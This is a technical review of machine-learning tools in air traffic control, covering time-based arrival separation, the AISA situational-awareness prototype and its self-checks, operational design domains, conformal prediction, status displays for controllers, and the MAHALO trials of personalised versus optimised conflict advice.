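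After the switch, a follower that was correctly spaced at 4.3 miles may be inside a 5-mile minimum, and this could happen to several pairs at once. Controllers need to know in advance whether to slow the followers, send some of them around for another approach or let them land, and they need to practise the procedure.

### In service, but probably without machine learning

In March 2015 Heathrow became the first airport in the world to introduce time-based separation, according to SESAR Deployment Manager's *Time based separation at Heathrow Airport*. The change is expected to save almost 100,000 minutes of flight time and 23,000 tonnes of fuel by 2030. Cappellazzo reports that Amsterdam and Gatwick were also using time-based separation by 2025, and that Heathrow added separate distances for pairs of aircraft types in December 2024. Vienna, Dublin, Zurich and several other airports had plans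 to adopt time-based separation or were interested in it.

None of this shows that machine-learned models are in live use. SESAR JU's 2022 account of Heathrow describes a fixed reference profile of airspeeds, which the tool adjusts for the wind. Cappellazzo presents machine learning as an enhancement to the tool and names no airport that uses it. SESAR JU's undated page *Enhanced optimised runway delivery for arrivals (eORD) with machine learning* describes the enhanced version as under development.

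In EASA's example, the models calculate a new distance for every covered pair in live operations. They are trained beforehand, so they do not change between updates. EUROCONTROL calls its machine-learning service "calibration", which may wrongly suggest that the models are used only before the tool enters service.

Fixed models can become outdated. If an airline started flying its approaches 10 knots faster, the tool would still treat that airline as covered, and the buffers could be too small until someone noticed. The framework of De Petris and colleagues does not include live monitoring, and EASA's example leaves recording operational data to the company that builds the models into the control centre's equipment. That company or the provider could compare predicted and actual flying times after each landing, and return an airline to the cautious calculations when the prediction errors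 for its flights increased.

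## The AISA project: telling controllers what the system knows and where its limits lie

The arrival-spacing tool can respond to an unfamiliar flight by leaving a larger gap, so controllers lose little if they do not know that it has switched to cautious calculations. A conflict-detection tool has no equally safe default. If it cannot determine whether two aircraft will pass safely, the controller needs to know this in order to assess them instead.

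AISA (AI Situational Awareness Foundation for Advancing Automation), a European research project that ran from 2020 to 2022, built an experimental system that monitored traffic and checked some of its own predictions. According to Johannes Kepler University Linz's *AISA*, one aim was to find out how far such a system can detect false estimates by its machine-learned parts. Situational awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. For example, a controller notices two aircraft at the same level, realises that their routes cross and works out when they will lose separation. The project's coordinator, Tomislav Radišić of the University of Zagreb, says in CORDIS's *AI assistant helps air traffic controllers maintain situational awareness* that most earlier work had automated particular tasks, such as detecting conflicts. AISA instead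 tried to build a foundation that many tasks could share.

### Facts, rules and predictions

AISA stores its picture of the traffic in a knowledge graph, a database that represents facts as links between things. One link might connect a flight to its current level, and another to the level the controller has cleared it to. Schrefl, Neumayr and colleagues (*Creating an ATC knowledge graph*, 2022) took much of the graph's vocabulary from standard formats for exchanging flight and airspace data, then interviewed and observed controllers to find out what was missing, such as the agreements between neighbouring sectors. The system builds a new graph for each snapshot of the traffic, taken every 5 to 60 seconds.

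A reasoning program applies written rules to these facts. One rule checks whether an aircraft will reach the level at which it must leave the sector. Suppose an aircraft at 30,000 feet must leave the sector at 34,000, and the exit point is 40 nautical miles away. At 480 knots it will get there in five minutes, so it must climb at 800 feet a minute. If it is climbing at 600, the program reports that it will not reach the level in time, and the controller can check the reasoning with the same numbers.

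Written rules can also be wrong, but people can find the mistakes by reading them. *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule for deciding that an aircraft is climbing towards its cleared level. The aircraft must not be at that level, must be higher than in the previous snapshot, and must have a non-zero vertical rate. An aircraft that has passed its cleared level and is still climbing also meets all three conditions. AISA has a separate warning for that case, so the gap may be harmless.

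Three machine-learned modules predict aircraft paths, conflicts between aircraft and traffic complexity. The conflict module, trained on historical flights, uses each aircraft's position, heading, level, speed and vertical rate to predict how close a pair will come and when. The rules then discard pairs predicted to stay far apart.

Schrefl and colleagues hoped that combining neural networks with written rules would offset the networks' opacity and the rules' inability to learn. It does so only in part. AISA can show that a conflict warning came from a predicted distance of 3 miles, but the rules cannot explain why the module predicted that distance.

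### How AISA checks itself

*Artificial Situational Awareness Assessment of a Novel ATC Support System* (Tukarić, Samardžić and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple run-time monitor that checks the inputs and outputs of AISA's conflict module. The graph contains statistics on the module's training data, and the monitor reports how far each new input deviates from the training average. It also compares the outputs with basic calculations. Other rules check the format of incoming data, for example that a flight level is a number.

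*Report on Human-Machine Distributed Situation Awareness* (Häusler Hermann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) found that the input and output checks worked. The module was only 70% accurate, however, and some of its predictions were inconsistent. Such checks are best at catching impossible results, such as two aircraft meeting in 30 seconds when they need two minutes to cover the distance between them. A prediction that two aircraft will pass 6 miles apart when they will actually pass 4 miles apart looks reasonable, so the checks could miss it.

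Tukarić and colleagues also rated AISA on a published scale of machine awareness from 0 to 5 and concluded that it conditionally reaches level 5. This rating is weak evidence of reliability. They judged each level by AISA's best-performing part, and every level requires a robust interpretation of the data. AISA's format rules catch some faulty inputs and miss others, so it meets that requirement only partially and therefore only partially reaches even level 0.

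The system was also slow. In one recorded exercise that Schrefl and colleagues ran on a laptop, it took between 2.6 and 24 seconds to process a snapshot, with a median of 11.7, and processing took longer as aircraft entered the sector. In 24 seconds, two aircraft flying head-on at 450 knots each close by 6 nautical miles, which is more than the separation minimum. CORDIS gives a later figure of about 5 seconds. Scale could still be a problem, since *Knowledge Graph Lakehouse* (2026) warns that a single graph of European air traffic may become very large.

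### The comparison with controllers

The project recruited 20 licensed controllers from Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control provider, to compare AISA's picture of the traffic with theirs. Each worked alone in a familiar sector on an unfamiliar simulator. After two introductory exercises, they handled four scenarios in random order, each with 19 to 32 aircraft and lasting 5 to 23 minutes. People playing the pilots sometimes disobeyed instructions, for example by flying through their cleared level or ignoring an instruction to change speed. In one scenario, two military areas opened and closed in turn.

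Samardžić and colleagues randomly chose 20 of the 80 main exercises and counted how often the controllers and AISA dealt correctly with five kinds of event.

| Event | Number | Controllers correct | AISA correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft not following an instruction | 458 | 440 (96%) | 458 (100%) |
| Transfer to the next sector | 307 | 303 (99%) | 307 (100%) |
| New aircraft calling the sector | 533 | 529 (99%) | 533 (100%) |
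| Restricted airspace | 120 | 119 (99%) | 120 (100%) |
| Conflict | 78 | 62 (79%) | 68 (87%) |

All ten of AISA's failures occurred in the task involving conflicts, the only one of these tasks that relied on machine learning. It made no mistakes where it used written rules.

Samardžić and colleagues scored AISA and the controllers differently, so the table does not show that AISA understood the traffic better. The controllers had to act, and they failed if they did not correct a disobedient pilot within 30 seconds or if a conflict set off the short-term alert. AISA only had to produce the right message. With new aircraft, for instance, it had to register the first radio call, while the controller had to mark the correct flight on the screen. AISA also worked from recordings instead of live traffic, so its processing time probably did not count against it.

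These scores count misses but not false alarms. A program that reported a conflict between every pair of aircraft would have scored 78 out of 78. False alarms matter a great deal in this task because there are so many pairs. Twenty aircraft form 190 pairs, so a module that wrongly flags 1% of them produces about two false conflicts per snapshot. Häusler Hermann and colleagues found that both the controllers and AISA missed some conflicts and reported others that did not exist.

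The difference in conflict detection, 62 against 68 out of 78, is also small and could easily be chance (a simple test of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.2). The controllers may also have done worse than they would at work, because the simulator lacked some of Skyguide's usual safety alerts and they had no planner. AISA's detection of every pilot who disobeyed instructions is a stronger result. Such checks are tedious for people but easy to automate with rules, which suggests using the system to cover what controllers tend to overlook.

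In a second simulation, controllers received AISA's findings as spoken messages. Häusler Hermann and colleagues report that the controllers detected some conflicts earlier and solved them faster than without the messages. But the speech distracted them and added to their workload, since they already spend most of their time listening to pilots. Afterwards, half the controllers were willing to trust future AI tools, about a third were neutral and a fifth were negative.

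### Deriving limits from the operation

AISA's monitor compares new inputs with the training data, which shows what the module was trained on but not what the operation will require of it. The operational design domain (ODD) should state both. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) have proposed a way to derive an ODD, first in Werner's (2025) thesis, *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations*, and then in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*.

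Engineers begin by describing who will use the system and for what, including scenarios outside its limits. They list the operating conditions for the whole system and mark each as included or excluded. Next they divide the system into functions, identify those that use machine learning and decide which conditions affect them. They then express these conditions in terms of the data the machine-learning component will receive, adding the expected distribution and source of each parameter. Finally, experts review the list.

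The DLR researchers applied the method to a cockpit collision-avoidance system. The system operates between 10,000 and 66,000 feet, but the neural network that advises pilots to climb or descend needs only the difference in height between two aircraft. Each aircraft may climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet a minute, and the network looks at most 60 seconds ahead. Two aircraft can therefore close a height difference of 10,000 feet in that time, so the network's ODD covers differences of up to 10,000 feet either way.

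For the network that advises turns, the method produced a list of 16 parameters, compared with six in the ODD that the MLEAP consortium wrote for a similar system. The longer list includes aircraft type, so it excludes helicopters, which MLEAP's would allow. The DLR researchers filled in the distribution only for parameters with a single fixed value. A monitor would also need the other distributions, but these depend on data that developers have yet to collect.

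Some of the fixed values are unrealistic. Following earlier research, the ODD sets the pilot's reaction time to 0 seconds and assumes that GPS has no error. Taken literally, the ODD excludes every real flight. Listing these assumptions in a table does make them easy for a reviewer to reject.

### Ordinary values in unusual combinations

The DLR researchers acknowledge that their table cannot express conditions that link several parameters. The table gives a separate range for each parameter, so a simple range check accepts any combination of values within those ranges.

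Suppose the ODD of a climb model includes a turboprop, a jet and speeds from 200 to 500 knots, but the turboprop never flew faster than 300 knots in the training data. If a flight plan wrongly lists a jet as the turboprop and it flies at 450 knots, the type and the speed each pass the range check. A check on the joint distribution, which describes how often values occur in combination, would find no training examples of the turboprop near 450 knots.

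For two numerical inputs, engineers can measure how unusual a combination is with the Mahalanobis distance, d. If z₁ and z₂ are the inputs' distances from their averages, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose level and speed have a correlation of 0.9 in the training data, because aircraft generally fly faster higher up. An aircraft 1.5 standard deviations above average in both gives d² = 2.4, which is ordinary. An aircraft 1.5 standard deviations above average in level but 1.5 below in speed gives d² = 45, and normally distributed data exceed 9.2 only 1% of the time. AISA's monitor, which reports deviations from the average, would treat these two cases alike if it considered each input separately.

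Checking inputs in combination becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. If engineers divide each of the conflict module's five inputs per aircraft into ten bands, there are 100,000 combinations for one aircraft and 10 billion for a pair. Most will be missing from any training set, including many that the model would handle well. Engineers therefore have to decide how far an input can be from the nearest training examples before the system warns controllers, and a strict limit will cause many false warnings.

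Input checks can miss the heavy long-haul flights, so a monitor should also track the overall mix of flights. Suppose 2% of departures are normally long-haul, and the monitor warns engineers when a batch of 50 departures includes five or more. With the normal mix, about one batch in 300 triggers a false warning, or one every five or six weeks at an airport with 400 departures a day. If the long-haul share rises to 30%, almost every batch will trigger a warning. But the monitor checks only complete batches, so about 15 long-haul flights may already have climbed through the sector with poor predictions.

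### How wrong a prediction might be

Input checks give little indication of how large the error in a particular prediction may be. Conformal prediction, which the MLEAP study considered briefly, uses past errors to put a range around each new prediction. *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023) applies it to controllers' workload. The method could also be used with a module that predicts the closest distance between two aircraft.

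Suppose engineers rank the errors of 99 past predictions that played no part in training. If a new case comes from the same mix as the old ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past error. In general, for n past errors and an accepted miss rate α, engineers use the error in position

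k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The method works for any model and requires no assumption about the shape of the errors.

If the 90th error is 1.8 miles, a predicted distance of 9 miles becomes a band from 7.2 to 10.8 miles, and the pair will probably keep the 5-mile minimum. A prediction of 6.2 miles becomes a band from 4.4 to 8 miles, so the controller should treat the pair as a possible conflict. With only 99 past errors, the true coverage of a particular band could easily be 85% or 95%. A larger sample would reduce this uncertainty.

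Because the 90% is an average, it depends on the mix of traffic. Suppose the band contains the true distance for 95% of pairs in level flight but only 45% of pairs in which one aircraft is climbing. If climbing pairs are a tenth of the total, overall coverage is exactly 90%. If a new procedure raises their share to 40%, coverage falls to 75%, but the band on the screen does not widen. The band is therefore most misleading when the traffic has changed, which is when controllers most need a warning.

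Engineers can calculate separate bands for level and climbing pairs if they have enough past cases of each. They can also count how often recent results fall outside the band. With 90% coverage, about ten results in 100 independent predictions should fall outside, and the chance of 18 or more is only 1%. With a limit of 18, engineers would detect a drop to 75% coverage about 96% of the time.

In conflict detection, however, the true result is often unknown. When the module predicts that two aircraft will pass 3 miles apart, the controller turns one of them, and nobody finds out how close they would have come. The errors that engineers can measure come mostly from pairs that needed no intervention, so a band based on them may be wrong for the pairs the tool is meant to find. To estimate the missing errors, engineers would have to simulate what would have happened without the turn.

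### What to tell the controller, and when

Few of these statistics should appear on a controller's screen. A change in the traffic mix that takes hours to detect mainly concerns engineers and supervisors, who can restrict or withdraw the tool. A controller needs to know which aircraft the tool can no longer assess. The warning has to come early enough to act on, as EASA asks, and it should specify what has been lost, which the red marking at Zurich in 2002 did not. A conflict tool might distinguish three states.

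| State | What the display shows | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The time of the last completed conflict search | Uses the tool and keeps scanning |
| Degraded | "Climbing aircraft not checked", with those flights marked | Separates them without the tool, for example by keeping one level until it has passed the other |
| Outside limits | "Conflict search off since 14:32", with the last conflicts it found | Searches all the traffic, while the supervisor reduces it or sends a second controller |

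The time of the last search shows that the tool is still working, which the silent alert at Zurich could not do. For a system as slow as AISA's prototype, it would also show the controller how old the traffic picture is. The list of recent conflicts gives the controller a starting point after a failure, and AISA's stored snapshots could supply that list.

How much notice controllers need depends on what the tool has been doing for them. If it has been resolving conflicts itself and suddenly stops, the controller may need a minute to look at every aircraft in the sector. Going by the average delays in the PASS study, the controller may then need 10 seconds to give an instruction and the pilot another 10 to respond. Climbing 1,000 feet at 1,500 feet a minute takes 40 seconds more. The total is two minutes for one conflict, and longer for two.

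A tool can warn controllers early about some limits, such as a thunderstorm approaching the sector, but not about a sudden fault. It should therefore resolve every conflict well over two minutes ahead, so that a person can take over the traffic at any time. A tool that waits until the last two minutes may avoid some unnecessary turns, but controllers cannot realistically act as its backup.

False warnings limit how much a monitor can usefully report. Suppose one flight in 1,000 is outside the tool's limits, and the monitor detects 90% of those flights but also flags 2% of ordinary ones. Only about one warning in 23 would be correct. Requiring controllers to acknowledge each one, as the German investigators recommended for the audible conflict alert after Überlingen, would add work without making them much more attentive. An uncertain flight may need only a small mark on its label, with sound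 reserved for the loss of the whole function.

### Evidence from tests with controllers

AISA's results support being selective about what to tell controllers. Its rules detected non-compliance at once, but Samardžić and colleagues caution that immediate notification can take up a controller's attention unnecessarily, and they leave the right timing to further study. Häusler Hermann and colleagues conclude that a future display must present urgent and less urgent matters differently. They also found a conflict between looking far ahead, which helps a system optimise traffic, and controllers' wish to deal with the most pressing problems first. CORDIS reports similar advice to warn controllers only of important matters that cannot wait.

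This is still limited evidence about status displays. AISA's spoken messages were about the traffic, and the second simulation used an early version of the system, so its results cannot be used to separate the value of the information from the drawbacks of speech. Radišić told the SESAR Joint Undertaking that the project had only a rudimentary interface and that much integration work remained.

AISA's successor, AWARE, connected the assistant to an actual ATM system and added an interface and adjustable levels of automation. According to CORDIS, the assistant is expected to reduce controllers' workload and increase capacity. Those benefits from the assistant as a whole would not show whether controllers notice when part of it fails.

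Few experiments from 2025 and 2026 appear to isolate the effect of showing controllers a tool's uncertainty or status. Related trials, such as TAPAS and ARTIMATION, tested explanations for individual pieces of advice, but a controller can understand a piece of advice and still not know that the tool has stopped checking climbing aircraft.

A direct test would give controllers the same traffic with and without the status display and disable part of the tool without telling them beforehand. Researchers could measure how long controllers took to notice, whether they then separated the affected aircraft in time, and how much work the display added when nothing was wrong. The test should include false warnings at a realistic rate, in sessions long enough for controllers to get used to them. AISA's longest scenario lasted 23 minutes, which is probably too short for anyone to become complacent.

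## The MAHALO trials: advice that matches the controller's own style

When a conflict tool is working, controllers still have to decide whether to follow its advice. MAHALO (Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation), a European project that ran from 2020 to 2022, compared two ways of making this decision easier. One is to propose the solution the controller would have chosen anyway. The other is to propose the solution that scores best and explain why.

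The first approach relies on conformance, which is how closely a system's advice matches the way a controller would solve the same problem. The second relies on what the project calls transparency, which in its trials meant how much the display showed about the reasons for a piece of advice.

In an earlier project, MUFASA, researchers disguised recordings of controllers' own solutions as advice from a computer. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) reports that the 16 controllers accepted advice matching their own solutions more often than other advice, agreed with it more and responded to it faster, but still rejected their own solutions a quarter of the time.

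Westin, Borst and Hilburn looked for the reason in a 2015 study of 14 Swedish controllers, *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*. The nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 proposals that matched their own style and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's style, a difference that could easily be chance. The five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20 proposals. Two participants admitted accepting advice they disagreed with, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence that controllers think the advice is good.

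### How the hybrid system worked

One part of MAHALO's system was a convolutional neural network, a type suited to images, that learned from controllers' recorded solutions. Its input was a small picture called a solution space diagram, which marks in red the headings and speeds that would bring a selected aircraft into conflict. Its output was one of 16 bands of heading change, such as 11 to 15 degrees right.

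The researchers wanted to train a separate network for each controller, but each controller had supplied only 36 solutions, or about two per band, and the personal networks did not learn reliably. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that the team instead looked for patterns in how each person had solved repeats of the same conflict and built the personal advice from those. Only the group model, which used everyone's solutions, came from the neural network. The trials therefore tested personalised advice, but not whether machine learning can produce it from so little data.

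The other part optimised. It used Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that estimates the long-term value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After each attempt, the program corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward, s′ the next situation, η the size of the correction and γ the weight given to later rewards. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. MAHALO's program adjusted the target separation and look-ahead time of a conventional algorithm rather than choosing headings directly. That algorithm treats aircraft like electric charges, so that other aircraft repel and the destination attracts. The goals were to avoid losing separation and keep detours short.

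Both settings strongly affect the advice. If two aircraft are D miles apart, flying at the same speed on an exact collision course, turning one of them by an angle θ makes them pass at a distance

d = D sin(θ/2)

When the two aircraft are 50 miles apart, a 15-degree turn makes them pass 6.5 miles apart. If their tracks cross at 68 degrees, both fly at 450 knots and the controller waits two minutes, the distance between them falls to 33 miles. Making them pass 10.5 miles apart then takes a 37-degree turn.

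The program's advice differed between the two studies because the researchers gave it different options. In the first, it proposed early turns of about 15 degrees that aimed for 6.6 or 7.7 miles of separation. In the second, its advice came later and aimed for about 10.5 miles. The team called both "optimal", so the word means the best result under the researchers' settings, not the single best way to separate the aircraft.

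### The two field studies

The first study took place in Italy in December 2021 and January 2022, and the second in Malmö, Sweden, in March and April 2022. The project's publications give the number of controllers as 34, 35 or 36. The amount of training data is consistent with 36, and Westin and colleagues analysed results from 32 of them, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

In the first session, each controller solved six short conflict scenarios six times without advice. The researchers rotated the traffic picture so that the repeats were hard to recognise. Four to six weeks later, the controllers returned for 18 runs with advice. Two of the conflicts, with tracks crossing at 68 and 134 degrees, appeared nine times each, once for every combination of three kinds of advice and three levels of transparency.

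| | Kinds of advice | Levels of transparency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Personal, from the controller's own solutions | A line showing the proposed heading |
| 2 | Group, from all the controllers' solutions | The line and the solution space diagram |
| 3 | Optimised, using no controller's solutions | The line, the diagram and a text giving the target separation |

Software did the routine work while the controller supervised it and responded to one proposed turn per run. Controllers could accept the turn, adjust it by a few degrees, reverse its direction or change the aircraft's level instead. In Sweden they could also reject it and move the other aircraft. The simulator recorded how quickly they responded and how far their response moved the separation from the advice's target. It then paused while they rated how much they agreed with the advice, how well they understood it and how similar it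 was to their own solution. They rated their workload at the end of each run.

The project also set out to measure trust. *Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, by Bonelli, Borst and colleagues, lists it among the subjects of a 13-item questionnaire. Westin and colleagues do not report the answers, so their results cover acceptance and agreement, not trust.

### Results by site and conflict

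Controllers responded differently to the three kinds of advice, but their preferences varied between the two sites and the two conflicts.

| Study and crossing angle | Target of optimised advice | Agreement ratings | Average change to the target separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68° | 6.6 miles | Optimised above personal and group | Optimised 0.54 miles, group 1.52, personal 1.62 |
| Italy, 134° | 7.7 miles | No overall difference | No significant difference |
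| Sweden, 68° | 10.7 miles | Personal and optimised above group | Personal 0.70 miles, group 1.45, optimised 2.02 |
| Sweden, 134° | 10.5 miles | Personal and group above optimised | Largest for optimised |

The three differences in agreement are unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003 or less). Workload differed in only one of the four cases, and only just (p = 0.044). Response time also differed in one case, where Swedish controllers answered personal advice faster than group advice. There were 16 tests of whether the kind of advice affected agreement, workload, response time or separation, and eight were significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one significant result, which could easily be the one for workload.

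Transparency had no significant overall effect on any measure. In the Italian 134-degree conflict, controllers given fuller explanations agreed more with group advice but less with personal and optimised advice.

The task may have been too simple for explanations to help. In Sweden, at least half of the understanding ratings for personal advice were 5 or 6 out of 6, even when the display showed only a line. Most controllers can see why one turn would separate two aircraft, but they might have more trouble with a plan involving several.

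### The case for matching advice

CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation* points out that advice can add work, because the controller has to compare it with their own plan. A controller who recognises the proposal as their own solution has little left to check. Optimised solutions can also look erratic to controllers and be awkward to express in standard radio phrases, according to *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026).

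The Swedish results mostly support matching. Personal advice was among the best rated in both conflicts. Controllers also changed it less than optimised advice, although in the 68-degree conflict that difference could be due to chance.

The Italian 68-degree result seems to contradict this, because controllers preferred the optimised advice. They also rated it as more similar to their own solutions than the advice meant to copy them. The copy may have been poor, because it was based on six solutions per controller, and most controllers had varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction or by how much. However, controllers rated agreement and similarity in the same pause, and people may call advice similar to their own because they like it.

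The separation each controller usually aimed for is better evidence, because the researchers measured it weeks earlier. They divided the controllers into two groups, one whose usual separation was closer to the optimised advice and one whose was further from it. In the Italian 134-degree conflict with the fullest explanation, the median change to the target was zero in the closer group and 2.6 miles in the other. In the same condition in Sweden, the medians were 1.1 and 3.2 miles.

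These are two of 84 comparisons between the groups, so some apparent differences will be due to chance. Eleven comparisons were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about four, and ten of those eleven showed a better response from the closer group. The overall pattern is believable, although no single result is strong.

Timing could also explain the difference between the countries. Optimised advice appeared about 20 seconds into the Italian runs but after 96 to 114 seconds in the Swedish ones, later than most personal advice. By then, many controllers had probably made a plan, so some of their resistance may have been to the lateness of the advice rather than its unfamiliar style.

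### Weak habits and the second opinion

Advice that matches a controller's style can copy poor habits as well as good ones. In *Learning for Air Traffic Management*, Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023), several of whom were researchers on the trial, warn that imitating individuals could make the whole system less efficient, and they recommend checking personalised advice against performance targets. Yet in summarising the theory, they describe matching advice as "doing the right thing", which assumes that the controller's habit is right.

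The trials cannot settle this because they measured how controllers received the advice, not the delay or risk it caused. The published design also included no deliberately wrong advice. If a controller habitually turns aircraft too late, an accurate personal model will propose late turns and the controller will probably accept them, which would count as a success by the trials' measures.

Like NATS's backup in 2023, a model that copies the controller also provides no independent opinion. A separate conflict-detection program can still alert a controller who has missed a conflict, even if the proposed solution follows that controller's style. A conventional tool can then check that the proposed turn preserves the separation minimum. With both in place, the controller lacks a second opinion only on which safe solution is best.

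MAHALO's system always proposed turning one aircraft, while some controllers prefer to turn both slightly. CORDIS notes that such advice pushes controllers towards a particular way of solving the problem, even when the system is meant to adapt to them.

### The case for explaining different advice

More explanation generally made the response worse among controllers whose usual separation was far from the optimised target, although Westin and colleagues had expected explanations to matter most when the system and the controller disagreed. The text stated exactly how far the target was from what these controllers wanted, but not why the system's solution was better than theirs. The researchers recommend explaining this as the next step.

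Westin and colleagues conclude that an explanation should help users judge whether advice suits the situation, even if they then accept less of it. This is a sensible aim, but the trial shows only that explanations helped controllers apply their preferences. Targets of 6.6 and 10.7 miles are both well above a 5-mile minimum, so controllers who changed either one were expressing a preference more than correcting an error.

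Explanations also take time to read. Transparency had no significant effect on response time in the trials, but the controllers had only one conflict to solve while software did the routine work. A controller with several conflicts might not read the text. Cocchioni and colleagues think that under time pressure most controllers want any workable solution, and that the target separation is then enough explanation.

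They go further and conclude that matching advice with little explanation is most beneficial, because transparency is unnecessary as long as the system does the right thing. The data do not support a claim this general. Transparency had no overall effect, and Italian controllers preferred optimised advice in one of the two conflicts. A controller also cannot know in advance whether the system is doing the right thing. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that participants were open to using the system but less enthusiastic about basing decisions on outputs they had not inspected.

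According to MAHALO's *High-level questions*, the project originally aimed to study how these effects change in degraded modes. The published trial tested only a working system, so it offers no evidence on whether controllers used to matching advice would notice when the system began to fail.

### From one controller to another

A personalised model has to generalise to its user's future decisions as well as to new traffic. Westin and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained a network for each of 12 novices. These networks predicted people's choices better than networks trained on the whole group, and they worked best for people who solved conflicts consistently. A model fitted to one controller may therefore suit another badly, and a model of an inconsistent controller may not match that controller's later decisions.

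How consistent controllers are depends on how consistency is defined. In 2015, Westin, Borst and Hilburn gave each participant the same conflict four times. Six of the 14 consistently moved the same aircraft, but only three consistently turned the same aircraft to the right. When the researchers considered only whether the turned aircraft passed in front of or behind the other, 11 counted as consistent.

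Even 11 consistent controllers out of 14 is weak evidence. The other three had split their choices two and two, so a controller needed only three matching choices out of four to count as consistent. A controller choosing at random would do that 62.5% of the time, so about nine of the 14 would look consistent by chance. All five experienced controllers were consistent by this definition, which suggests that personalisation may suit them better than it suits trainees.

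Personal models also need a lot of data. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), a review of 16 papers, describes two models that together took more than 570 recorded conflicts to train, or about 285 per controller. The models could predict only heading changes, although many controllers prefer to change levels.

Engineers would also need about 740 cases to test each controller's personal model, as with the speech recogniser, if they wanted to estimate how often it matches the controller with a margin of error of five percentage points. At MAHALO's rate of 36 conflicts in a three-hour session, that is 21 sessions per controller. A group model needs far fewer cases from each controller, but it may suit few of them if they disagree. In Sweden, group advice had the lowest agreement ratings in one conflict and did almost as well as personal advice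 in the other.

Letting controllers adjust one setting would be much simpler. Westin and colleagues suggest the target separation, since it appeared to matter most. Engineers could test a single tool across the whole permitted range, for example 6 to 11 miles, instead of a separate model for every person. At shift changes, the next controller has to understand what the last one was doing. Westin, Borst and Hilburn warn that personalised automation could make this harder, but a setting displayed on the screen is easy to pass on.

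### Compromises between style and efficiency

Later researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. One method in the 2025 survey generates several solutions between the controller's usual one and the most efficient one, then gives each a score:

score = λ × conformance + (1 − λ) × efficiency

Suppose a controller's usual turn scores 1 for conformance and 0.5 for efficiency, the most efficient turn scores 0.3 and 1, and a turn between them scores 0.8 on both. If λ is 0.5, the totals are 0.75, 0.65 and 0.8, so the system proposes the turn in between. In a test of this method, controllers liked advice that matched their own style best. They liked balanced advice almost as much, but were less accepting of purely efficient advice. A system may therefore be able to improve on a controller's habits without losing much acceptance.

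The best balance probably differs between people. The survey describes two controllers who judged each other's solutions. The more consistent controller accepted a colleague's solution only when it looked identical to their own. The other, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted the colleague's solutions because they seemed more efficient. Two people are too few to show that experience caused the difference.

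Westin, Borst and Hilburn propose starting with advice that matches the controller's own style and moving gradually towards better solutions as trust grows. The tool would then train the controller as well. But a controller who saw an unfamiliar proposal would need to know whether it was a planned improvement or a fault. If the tool adapted by learning in service, Issue 02 of EASA's guidance would not cover it.

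A display that shows which solutions are safe lets controllers choose in their own style without the system having to learn it, although they may not find the most efficient route. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, report that EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre introduced such a display in 2024, based on the same idea as MAHALO's diagram. They have used this idea to build a conventional search algorithm that finds conflict-free routes in about three milliseconds, but have not yet tested whether controllers understand its routes better.

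### The guidelines offered to EASA

The MAHALO team drew up twenty guidelines, thirteen of them about personalisation. The team recommends adapting the target separation to the controller, giving advice before the controller has decided what to do, and concentrating explanations on cases where the controller and the system disagree. It also recommends that the system look for the best solution rather than purely imitate the controller, taking account of the controller's preferences where appropriate and explaining itself when it goes against them.

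One guideline stated that advice based on a group's preferences did not increase acceptance or agreement. This fits the results for the Swedish 68-degree conflict but not the 134-degree one, where controllers agreed with group advice much more than with optimised advice. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) combines MAHALO's lessons with those of ARTIMATION, a project on explanations, and its revised list does not include this guideline.

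The team presented its guidelines to EASA experts. According to the revised paper, the discussion showed that the guidelines added detail to EASA's work on explainability, mainly on what controllers need during operations. The paper does not report that EASA adopted any of them. Another European project, HAIKU, has used the guidelines to design a digital assistant for people who coordinate air traffic over cities.

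The revised list is more cautious about when to explain. It recommends considering transparency for tasks without tight time limits, such as planning, because ARTIMATION's experts doubted that visual explanations would improve performance in conflict resolution.

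## The TAPAS and ARTIMATION trials: explaining advice to controllers

In the MAHALO trials, fuller explanations of a proposed turn had no overall effect on how controllers responded. Two other European projects from the same period studied explanations in more detail. TAPAS (Towards an Automated and exPlainable ATM System) built one tool for planning traffic a day ahead and another for resolving conflicts within minutes, then asked users of both when and how they wanted explanations. ARTIMATION showed people solutions to conflicts with three levels of explanation.

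### Ways to explain an output

One way to explain a complex model f is to train a simple model g, called a surrogate, to reproduce its outputs on many cases. The surrogate is often a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that people can follow from the inputs to the answer. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of cases x in which g(x) = f(x).

High fidelity does not guarantee a useful explanation. If a network leaves 95% of flights undelayed, a tree that always answers "no delay" has 95% fidelity but explains none of the delays. A deeper tree can reproduce the rare decisions too, but one that is ten questions deep may have 1,024 paths. Even when the tree and the network agree, they may reach the answer in different ways.

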